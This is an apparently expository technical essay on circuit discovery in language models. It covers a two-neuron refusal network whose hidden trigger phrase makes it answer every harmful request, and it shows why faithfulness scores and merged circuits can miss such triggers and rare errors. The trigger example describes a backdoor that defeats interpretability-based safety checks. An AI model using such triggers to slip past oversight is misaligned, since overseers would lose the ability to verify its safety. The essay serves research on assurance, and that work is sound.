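A network with two neurons is enough to show the difference. Its inputs are a, a number from 0 to 1 for how harmful a request is, and t, which is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The network computes a refusal score r:

```
 h1 = a
 h2 = ReLU(a + t - 1)
 r  = h1 - 2 * h2
 refuse if r >= 0.5
```

Suppose researchers look for a refusal circuit using only prompts without the trigger. On these prompts a + t − 1 equals a − 1, which is never positive, so h2 is always zero. Ablating h2 changes nothing, whether they replace it with zero, its average over these prompts or its value on another of them, because all three are zero. They would discard h2 and keep the circuit {h1}.

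| a | t | h2 | Network's score | Circuit's score | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | answers | answers |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | refuses | refuses |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | answers | answers |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | answers | refuses |

The circuit is a sound conditioned slice for the condition t = 0. For every a from 0 to 1,

> r = a − 2 × ReLU(a − 1) = a,

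which is exactly the circuit's score. The circuit refuses every request with a harmfulness of at least 0.5, so the network does too, provided that the trigger is absent. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

With the trigger present, h2 equals a, and

> r = a − 2a = −a.

The network's score is now never above zero, so it refuses nothing. Without the condition t = 0, the circuit is therefore unsound. The error is dangerous because anyone reasoning from the circuit would conclude that the network refuses all harmful requests, when it answers every one that contains the trigger.

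If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger and harmfulness were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the circuit and the network would make the same decision on 99.95 percent of prompts.

A slicer that traced dependences would have kept h2 because the formula for r uses it, so the static slice is the whole network. Dropping h2 is justified only under the condition, and even then it depends on the range of a. If a could reach 1.5, h2 would be 0.5 even without the trigger, and the network's score would be 0.5 rather than 1.5.

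### Why merging can fail

An obvious way to cover more inputs is to find circuits on many prompts and combine them. De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, in *Unions of Slices are not Slices*, showed that this can fail for programs. The program below is adapted from their example, and the criterion is the final value of `total`:

```
      full program         slice for n = 1   slice for n = 2    combined

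 1    n = input
 2    total = 10           total = 10                           total = 10
 3    extra = true                           extra = true       extra = true
 4    if n == 1:
 5        extra = false
 6    if extra:                              if extra:          if extra:
 7        total = 20                             total = 20         total = 20
```

When n is 1, line 5 changes `extra` to false, so line 7 doesn't run and `total` remains 10. When n is 2, line 5 doesn't run and line 7 sets `total` to 20. Each slice gives the right value for its own input. But the combined program sets `total` to 20 on both inputs, so it is wrong when n is 1.

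The combined program needs line 5, which prevents line 7 from running when n is 1. The slice for n = 1 could omit it because that slice doesn't contain line 7. The slice for n = 2 could omit it because line 5 doesn't run on that input.

The same can happen in a network. Suppose component u adds 0.2 to the refusal score and component v adds ReLU(1 − s), where s is a third component that is 1 on fiction prompts and 0 on others. The network refuses if the total is at least 0.5. On fiction, v adds 0, so the network scores 0.2, and the circuit {u} matches that exactly under zero ablation. On other prompts the network scores 1.2, and {u, v} matches that. Merging the two circuits gives {u, v}, which omits s. Zero ablation then sets s to 0 even on fiction, so the merged circuit scores 1.2 there and refuses requests that the network would answer.

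De Lucia and colleagues point to Hall's remedy, simultaneous dynamic slicing, which builds a single slice that preserves the program's behaviour on all the chosen inputs. They expect conditioned slices to have the same problem when their conditions differ. Merging should be safe when two slices cover the same inputs but different variables, or when they are static slices that preserve the program's dependences. Extra statements then only make the slice larger than necessary.

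Each attribution graph describes a single prompt, so overlaying several of them carries the same risk. Researchers can use the merged graph to choose which components to examine, but it may not match the network even on the prompts it came from. They would have to run it on each of those prompts to find out.

### Changing the words

Two studies from June 2026 measured how much circuits vary with the prompts used to find them, but interpreted the variation differently.

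In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target. The team drew the words from four frequency bands and added a fifth set that mixed all four. They ran the automated circuit search by Conmy and colleagues three times on each set in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

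In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared an average of 37 percent of their combined connections. Circuits from the same band shared only 39 percent, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts and very little from word frequency.

The circuits also worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In the largest model, their average accuracy was 88 percent on the band used to find them and 86 percent on the others. In another test, the team added the connections that appeared for only one set of words to those common to all five sets. Depending on the model, the improvement on other sets was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the set they came from. The team also copied the model's internal state at the last position from one prompt to another. In all but the smallest model, the prediction followed the copied state at least 94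 percent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The averages hide some failures. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72 percent accurate on rare words. Circuits also transferred well on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, but there, in four of the five models, circuits from common words did better on rare words than circuits from rare words did on common ones.

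The study also tested two ways of combining circuits. In the largest model, keeping only the connections found for all five sets preserved 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping those found for at least three sets preserved nearly all of it in every model except the smallest. The searches apparently found different routes through a redundant network, so few connections appeared every time. These results depended on ablating every unselected connection. When the team instead kept all outgoing connections from the selected components, accuracy for the connections common to all five sets rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

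To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when it began with one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table when it began with another. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and use of the table on feed-forward layers. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for the same cue. When tested on the other cue, a circuit chose the right answer 58 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent.

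This cue plays the same role in a trained network as the trigger does in the two-neuron network. Changing one token changes which components control the output, and a circuit found without that token barely does better than chance.

### Changing the phrasing

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, varied the template of the prompt rather than its words. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task in several templates and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, the circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also varied with the template in a small Pythia model and for two other tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and predicting a later year.

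Some of the variation between circuits was due to noise, since searching on different random batches of prompts from the same template also changed the circuit. A better method of scoring connections reduced this noise in many cases but did not remove the difference between templates. Training models to have few connections did not clearly help either, because it increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

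Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since there is no practical limit on the number of templates. They also doubt that changing a circuit will reliably control a model on untested phrasings. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Their third result concerns agreement on a single prompt. They measure how much the output changes between a normal prompt and an altered version, such as one with a plural noun in place of a singular one. If this change is Q_N for the network and Q_C for the circuit, the circuit's unfaithfulness is

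> U = |1 − Q_C / Q_N|,

and zero is a perfect match. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding more connections raised it to around 80. Wu and colleagues explain that a score from one prompt evaluates the model at a single point among its possible inputs.

The two-neuron network shows that a match at one point can be weak evidence that a circuit behaves like the whole network. Suppose we keep h2 and replace h1 with an average value of 0.5. Without the trigger, the circuit's score is then 0.5 for every request. This equals the network's score when a is 0.5, even though the circuit's score no longer depends on a.

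Very bad scores can also be misleading. If the network's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the unfaithfulness score is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues therefore consider most of the variation between prompts harmless. For a rare harm, however, a difference of 0.2 in probability would be far too large.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Wu and colleagues take the small overlap between templates as a sign that the model uses several redundant algorithms. The copying experiment shows that circuits with few connections in common can be interchangeable, so small overlap alone isn't enough to establish this.

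Still, the evidence from templates is harder to attribute to noise. In the copying task, circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, but in Wu and colleagues' study, only circuits for the same template were similar. Running each template's circuit on prompts from all the other templates could help settle the question. The case in which the model moved towards singular verbs suggests that some circuits would fail this test, but that is only one example.

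If the differing circuits do share a mechanism, that helps explain the behaviour. It provides less assurance, because a transfer test covers only the conditions somebody thought to try. If Bayat Makou and colleagues had tested their two-cue models only with the copying cue, the circuits would have transferred almost perfectly between searches, and nothing would have revealed the memorised table. Their main test was also too coarse for rare harms, because it could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

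### Conditions for language prompts

A conditioned slice is a more realistic goal than a static one for a language model, because a static slice would be about as large as the model. But the condition must be precise enough for a program to decide whether any given prompt meets it. Someone must also prove that the circuit matches the network, within the tolerance, on every prompt that meets the condition. In deployment, the system has to check each prompt and handle prompts that don't meet it some other way.

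"Ordinary user prompts" is not a condition in this sense, because there is no procedure for deciding which prompts are ordinary, and two people sorting the same prompts would disagree. A sample of past conversations doesn't settle which other prompts count. An attacker can also write in an ordinary style, and a trigger might be a common word.

A template with a fixed list of words for each gap is a proper condition, and a program could instantly check whether a prompt fits it. But even a narrow template can allow far too many prompts to test. The copying prompts use 16 different words from a list of 703 in each band, which allows about 3 × 10⁴⁵ prompts. Showing that a circuit matches on all of them would require a proof. Another limitation is that few real requests fit a template.

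Conditions on tokens can be broader. For example, a developer might accept only prompts that have at most 50 tokens and contain none from a prohibited list. If the trigger in the two-neuron network were a known phrase, a filter could enforce t = 0. But it is hard to know what to prohibit, and the proof would still have to cover every other short prompt, including nonsense, code and text in other languages.

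Another option is to define the inputs by a condition on the network's internal state, which avoids having to describe language. In the two-neuron network, the condition would be h2 = 0. In general, the circuit and the network give the same output if every omitted component produces exactly the value that replaces it in the circuit. Researchers could run the full network on each prompt to check whether this holds, and so whether an explanation based on the circuit applies. But they would not know in advance which prompts will pass, so this condition can't by itself establish that the network is safe over a given range of prompts.

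Harman and colleagues' own method combines a condition on inputs with a property the program should satisfy. It removes a statement only if that statement can't contribute to a violation on any input that meets the condition. A correct program can shrink to nothing, and any statements that remain are either faulty or ones the prover couldn't settle. They tried this on part of an engine controller, where a counter had to stay between zero and a limit. The slice for the end of the run was empty, so the counter always finishes within its range. The slice for just after the counter increases was not empty, and it showed that the counter can briefly exceed the limit.

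For a language model, the property would be that the reply contains no specified harm. Researchers would keep every component they couldn't prove irrelevant to that harm, so the circuit might be very large.

Any condition on prompts must also hold while the model writes its reply. Even if the prompt contains no trigger phrase, the model may write one. The proof therefore has to cover the prompt together with every partial reply the model might produce, or the system has to recheck the condition before each new token.

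## What faithfulness scores measure and what they miss

Researchers seldom have a proof that a circuit matches its network on every prompt in some range, and usually rely on a faithfulness score computed on a sample of prompts. Several formulas go by that name, and most reduce thousands of prompts to one average. If a network usually gets a task right, a circuit that also gets it right can have an excellent average even if it fails to reproduce most of the network's mistakes. This is a problem for safety if the harmful output is one of those mistakes.

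### The main formulas

Let m(M) be the full network's average score on a task over a set of prompts, and m(C) the circuit's. On the indirect-object task, the score for each prompt is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the two averages:

> |m(M) − m(C)|

The network averaged 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit of 26 heads achieved 87 percent of the network's performance.

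Later studies often use a normalised logit difference, which adds a baseline. Here m(∅) is the average score with every component ablated:

> F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the network averages 3.5, the circuit 3.2 and the fully ablated network 0.5, then F is (3.2 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.9. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better on average than the fully ablated network, and 1 means its average equals the full network's.

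KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens t, not just two of them:

> KL = Σₜ p_M(t) × ln(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

Answer agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the network rank the same answer highest, usually out of a fixed list of candidates. It can give a very different impression from KL divergence. If the network gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, their top answers differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

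All of these measures can overlook a missing backup, which is why Wang and colleagues added their completeness test. If K is the set of components removed from both the circuit and the network, the incompleteness score is

> |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|,

and it should be small for every possible K. Their test of minimality looks for components that the circuit doesn't need. For each component v, there should be some set K that makes this quantity large:

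> |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

The test removes the set K first because a component with a backup may look useless while the backup is still in place. Every head in the circuit passed, but removing some of them changed the score by only about 1 percent of the network's original average.

These extra tests matter because the wrong circuit can score better on faithfulness alone. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit with about half the heads, leaving out the backups and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its gap from the network was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, but they could show much more easily that it was incomplete.

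### Scores above 1

When F is above 1, the circuit gives the right answer a larger lead than the full network does. This usually means that the circuit leaves out components that reduce the lead. Suppose one component adds 4 to the lead, another subtracts 1, and the baseline is zero. The lead is 3 in the network but 4 in a circuit with only the first component, so F is 4/3, or about 1.33.

A circuit can also score below zero if it does worse than the fully ablated network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit that researchers had both found and tested on sentences that mention three people.

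If the behaviour is refusal, a faithfulness score above 1 means that the circuit refuses more readily than the network, probably because it lacks some of the components that push towards compliance. Anyone using the circuit to prove that the network is safe would then underestimate the harm.

### How averages hide errors

F compares averages, so a circuit's errors can cancel. Here are logit differences for four made-up prompts:

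| Prompt | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |

Both columns average 2, so F is exactly 1 when the baseline is zero. But the circuit's score differs from the network's on every prompt, and on the fourth the circuit gives the right answer where the network gives the wrong one. If we instead divide the circuit's score by the network's on each prompt and average the four results, we get 0.

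In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit scored substantially higher when they averaged the percentages for individual prompts than when they compared the averages, as Wang and colleagues had done. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues point out that such extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. But Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

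KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel when averaged, but the average can still hide rare failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases by combining 1,000 task prompts with 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement values. For the indirect-object circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit may become active only in such sentences.

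A circuit for predicting a later year did better. Its worst divergence was 5.31, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

The same paper calculates that with 1,049 random prompts, researchers can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of all such prompts have a divergence no higher than a level taken from the sample. Divergence on the remaining 1 percent could be arbitrarily high. Scores can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits. Geng and colleagues found that KL divergence favoured the worse of two circuits in 13 to 24 percent of pairs.

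### Early doubts about the scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues questioned what the existing faithfulness scores established. They listed six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which tokens to make the replacement. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had used seven different combinations of these choices.

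The choice of ablation method changed the scores considerably. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token gave lower scores than ablating only at the tokens the circuit specified. Using more reference prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation also raised the score.

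"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" argues that there is often no single correct ablation method, because the method helps to define the task. Its example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings were already known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can leave it out under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested search methods that used resampling against a reference circuit based on zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When the reference also used resampling, all three methods found it perfectly.

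Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the network should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The test allows the probability to be between 40 and 60 percent.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the original network's.
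- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits from compiled transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, one passed two tests and another passed one. The other two, the GPT-2 small circuits for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years, passed none. Removing about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or half of those in the later-year circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits had still captured something real, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the network's connections.

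Even the equivalence test is lenient in one respect, because it counts how often the circuit does better than the whole network but not by how much. A circuit that was far too confident on half the prompts and not nearly confident enough on the rest would pass.

### How the benchmark scores circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, MIB, was an attempt to standardise these measurements. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two goals, finding the components that help a model do a task and finding all the components that affect it. The benchmark has a score for each. Both use the normalised logit difference F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. If k is the proportion of connections kept, the scores are

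> CPR = ∫ F(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is better when it is higher. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is best at 0. A circuit with an F of 1.5 therefore improves its method's CPR but worsens its CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used these scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best methods had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the same task in Gemma-2, one method had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did.

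CMD is the more relevant score for safety, but it takes the absolute value only after averaging over prompts, so opposite errors on different prompts still cancel. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits, because half of the range of k consists of circuits with at least half the connections. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 5 percent of the connections and everything from 10 percent upwards, its CMD would still be only about 0.07.

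The benchmark also contains relatively few model errors. The competition used only models that were at least 75 percent accurate on the task. A separate part of the benchmark, on locating individual concepts inside a model, excludes every example the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

### Circuits that correct the network's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) split the test prompts by whether the full network answered correctly, then measured how often a circuit's answer matched the network's in each group. When the network was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as a match.

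On 100,000 indirect-object sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 884 times. The team tested four circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers. One was the circuit from Wang and colleagues. The others came from automated methods: the search by Conmy and colleagues, EAP-IG, which uses derivatives to estimate each connection's effect, and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the connections. These were the results with mean ablation:

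| Circuit | F | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Conmy and colleagues' search (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so guessing would reproduce about half of the network's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer, usually giving the right name when the network gave the wrong one. This happened even though all three automated methods were designed to match the network's probabilities, whether or not the network was right.

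An overall average almost completely hides the problem. If the network's error rate is ε, overall agreement is

> (1 − ε) × agreement on correct answers + ε × agreement on errors.

With an error rate of 1 percent, 99 percent agreement on correct answers and 15 percent on errors, this gives

> 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 15% ≈ 98.2%.

If the circuit had matched errors as well as it matched correct answers, the figure would be 99 percent, so missing most of the errors lowers it by less than one percentage point. If the error rate were 1 in 10,000, missing every error would lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

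GPT-2 small has a measured error rate of 0.884 percent. At that rate, the circuit from Wang and colleagues agrees with the network on about 98.8 percent of sentences. A program that always chose the right name would agree on 99.1 percent, although it would contain none of the network's computation.

### Close calls and rare examples

One possible explanation is that the network barely prefers the wrong name when it makes an error, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the network had chosen by almost the same margin, and found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. The circuit from Wang and colleagues still matched 94.9 percent of these correct answers and only 14.8 percent of the errors. For EAP-IG the figures were 81.9 and 42.4 percent, so small margins explain about a third of its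 gap.

Margins explain much more of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0 percent of the model's correct answers. Among correct answers paired with errors by margin, it matched only 46.7 percent, below its 54.9 percent agreement on errors. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after this pairing at several circuit sizes.

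Errors may also be hard to reproduce partly because few of the examples used to find a circuit are errors, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the harder ARC questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find circuits in Gemma-2 were errors, and a circuit with 1 percent of the connections still matched 80.3 percent of correct answers but only 54.4 percent of errors.

Giving errors more weight helps. When Zhang and colleagues repeated Conmy and colleagues' search on the indirect-object task with half the weight on errors, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. Correct answers are more than 100 times as common, so overall agreement would drop from about 98 to 91 percent. Anyone selecting circuits by their average score would therefore reject this change, though a safety researcher might gladly accept it.

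In some settings the gap shrinks or even reverses. Zhang and colleagues also tested a small transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation and gets it wrong about 35 percent of the time. With mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its correct answers. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean that a circuit matches errors much better. For a hand-built circuit in the same model, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

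Resampling also changed the results for the indirect-object circuit from Wang and colleagues, raising agreement on errors to 40.6 percent and lowering F from 0.956 to 0.644. Someone choosing between the two versions by F would have picked the one that missed more errors.

### Restoring the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then searched for parts of GPT-2 small that would make this circuit reproduce more errors. They considered every attention head at various positions in the sentence and penalised additions that made the circuit worse on correct answers. The search added 63 combinations of head and position to the original 26.

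On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 errors, the original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of the errors and the extended one 75.1 percent. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34 to 98.93 percent. (On a further sample of 5,200 sentences it fell by 0.85 points, which was more than the team had intended to allow.)

Two controls suggest that the choice of heads mattered. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17 to 41 percent of the errors. The other control shifted the original circuit's output towards the wrong name until it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit, and this reproduced 20.4 percent of the errors.

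The researchers traced how the added heads produced wrong answers. One example begins "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital" and continues with Courtney giving a bone to someone. The answer should be Sara, but GPT-2 small chooses Courtney. Some heads in the original circuit steer attention away from the repeated name, and the added heads alter the signal that those heads send. Copying the altered signal into the original circuit made it give the network's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

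The object in the sentence affects what the network does, even though a person explaining how to choose the right name would have no reason to mention it. When the team replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the circuit does badly when the object is romantic.

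The extended circuit still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors, even though it has more than three times as many parts. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

### From wrong names to harmful answers

None of these experiments involved harmful outputs, so applying them to safety is an inference. The arithmetic applies to any rare behaviour, but it is less certain that circuits will miss harmful outputs as they miss wrong names. They might, because a researcher who looks for a refusal circuit using requests that the model refuses will tend to find the components that produce refusal. If an unusual detail in another request makes the model comply, the components that respond to that detail may be outside the circuit, as the heads that respond to the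 object were. The always-refusing *SafeEvo* circuits are an extreme case, but their training objective makes them poor evidence of what an ordinary search would find.

The comparison could also fail because a jailbreak may make a model much more likely to comply than refuse, and a circuit would reproduce that large difference more easily than a small one between two names. Researchers can also search directly for the components behind harmful answers, as Mehrbod and colleagues did. The results on science questions and Python documentation show that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task and method.

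Scoring harmful and safe answers separately would help to show whether a circuit reproduces the harmful behaviour, but this requires examples of the harm. If 1 in 10,000 requests produces a harmful answer, collecting 100 of them would take about a million requests. If a test produces no harmful answers, agreement on them is undefined, and a high overall score shows only that the circuit matches the network's safe behaviour. Jailbreaks can provide more examples, but the circuit might match the network on those and still miss harmful answers that arise in other ways.

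### Explaining how a task is done

One could defend these circuits by saying they are meant to explain how a network does a task, so they don't need to include everything that sometimes interferes with it. An account of how a calculator adds doesn't have to cover what happens when the battery is low. Mueller and colleagues accept that finding the components that help with a task is a valid goal.

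An explanation of success can also predict some failures, as Wang and colleagues showed with their sentences that repeated both names. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why the sentences cause failures, but the circuit did point to a real weakness. It doesn't reveal the weakness involving the word "bone", because it lacks the relevant heads.

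The defence works when researchers want to know how a network succeeds, or want ideas about which components to study or modify. It works only partly when they want to find failures. On 100,000 sentences, the circuit from Wang and colleagues would give the wrong name about 630 times, and GPT-2 small would also get about 134 of those sentences wrong. GPT-2 small would therefore fail on about one in five of the sentences the circuit gets wrong, compared with fewer than one in 100 of all the sentences. This would make the circuit a useful guide to where to look, although it would miss GPT-2 small's other 750 errors.

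The defence fails for assurance because of those 750 errors. If choosing the wrong name were harmful, the circuit would look safe on all of those sentences. Knowing how the network chooses the right name would not make up for this, because a safety property concerns what the network does when it fails.

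## How ablation changes the components that remain

Ablation changes the inputs that a circuit's retained components receive, so they may compute something different from what they compute in the whole network. This applies to the 26 attention heads in the indirect-object circuit, even though they have the same weights there as in GPT-2 small. Reps and Yang's theorem rules out such changes for program slices, where every retained statement computes the same values as before, but nothing similar holds for circuits in general.

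Suppose a retained component computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u comes from inside the circuit and v from outside it. On half the prompts v is 0 and on the other half it is 2, so its average is 1. When u is 0.5, the component's output is:

| | Prompts with v = 0 | Prompts with v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1.5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resample ablation | 0 or 1.5 | 0 or 1.5 |

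Zero ablation makes the component look inactive. Mean ablation gives it an output it never has in the full network when u is 0.5. Resample ablation gives realistic outputs, but about half of them are wrong for the prompt. A slicer would avoid the problem by keeping whatever computes v, since the component reads v.

Geng and colleagues call this change in inputs "context distortion". In October 2026 they published tests of whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

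### Choosing the worse of two circuits

The tests compared pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit might match the network better just by containing more of it. Each circuit received two scores. F was an ordinary faithfulness score, the KL divergence on 100 prompts with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The team calculated it separately for zero, mean and resample ablation. Q was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full network's, mistakes included, and it always used resample ablation. (On the later-year task, Q instead counted any later year as correct.) If B is the circuit with the better Q and W the one with the worse Q, F misranks the pair when

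> Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Four of the 14 tasks used circuits that earlier researchers had found in pretrained language models, including those for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years. The other ten used small transformers whose workings were already known.

In the first experiment, the team took a known circuit and swapped some of its components, from a single one up to three quarters of them, for others outside it. On the four language-model tasks, F misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 percent of pairs of edited circuits under resample ablation. When F used zero ablation, the rate on the later-year task rose from 4.4 to 53.4 percent, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that F ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when the team compared the original indirect-object circuit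 with its edited versions. F misranked only 3.9 percent of those pairs under zero ablation, compared with 33.9 percent under mean ablation.

The same thing happened with circuits from automated searches. The team ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that came from the same method. These are the results for the language-model tasks under resample ablation:

| Search method | Pairs misranked |
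|---|---|
| Edge-SP, which trains a mask over connections | 13.2% |
| EAP, which estimates effects from derivatives | 15.9% |
| Conmy and colleagues' search | 20.6% |
| EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP | 24.4% |

Changing the formula for F had little effect on how often it misranked pairs of circuits. Across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0 percent of pairs, logit differences 16.4 percent and probability differences 17.6 percent. All three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between them is limited evidence that a ranking is right.

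Most of these mistakes were small. Under resample ablation, the median loss in Q was 0.67 percentage points. The team ran each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, that loss is two answers out of 300. Some misranked pairs may be circuits of equal quality that differed by chance. Only 36 of 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Large losses were more common under zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

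To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss in Q of at least half a point. They kept the circuits unchanged but gave some of the excluded connections the signals they carry in the full network. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, the search succeeded at its smallest setting, which typically restored the missing inputs of one component.

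This is good evidence that F depends on the inputs that ablation changes. It is weaker evidence that the rankings reversed because the correct signals were restored, since the search tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and each pair has only two possible rankings. If arbitrary changes to the inputs also reverse rankings fairly often, many of the 96 would have reversed without the correct signals. The team ran no matched random controls, such as giving the same connections signals from unrelated prompts.

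Q also comes from ablated circuits, which is a weakness. Under Q, the better circuit is the one that more closely matches the network when its missing inputs are replaced with values from other prompts. When F uses zeros and Q uses resampling, a high misranking rate partly reflects disagreement between the two ablation methods, and neither is certain to be right about the mechanism.

One option is to score a circuit under several types of ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports scores for zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with values from altered prompts. It also keeps negative scores. For refusal, a negative score could mean that components which help the full network refuse favour compliance when they run alone.

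### What pruning can create

A circuit can outperform the network it came from, as faithfulness scores above 1 show. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that circuits for subject–verb agreement had a median accuracy of 77.7 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the original model. The paper attributes this to ablation removing distracting pathways, but the circuits came from a version of the model that had been trained further, which may also have helped. Either way, good performance on a task doesn't show that a circuit works the way the network does.

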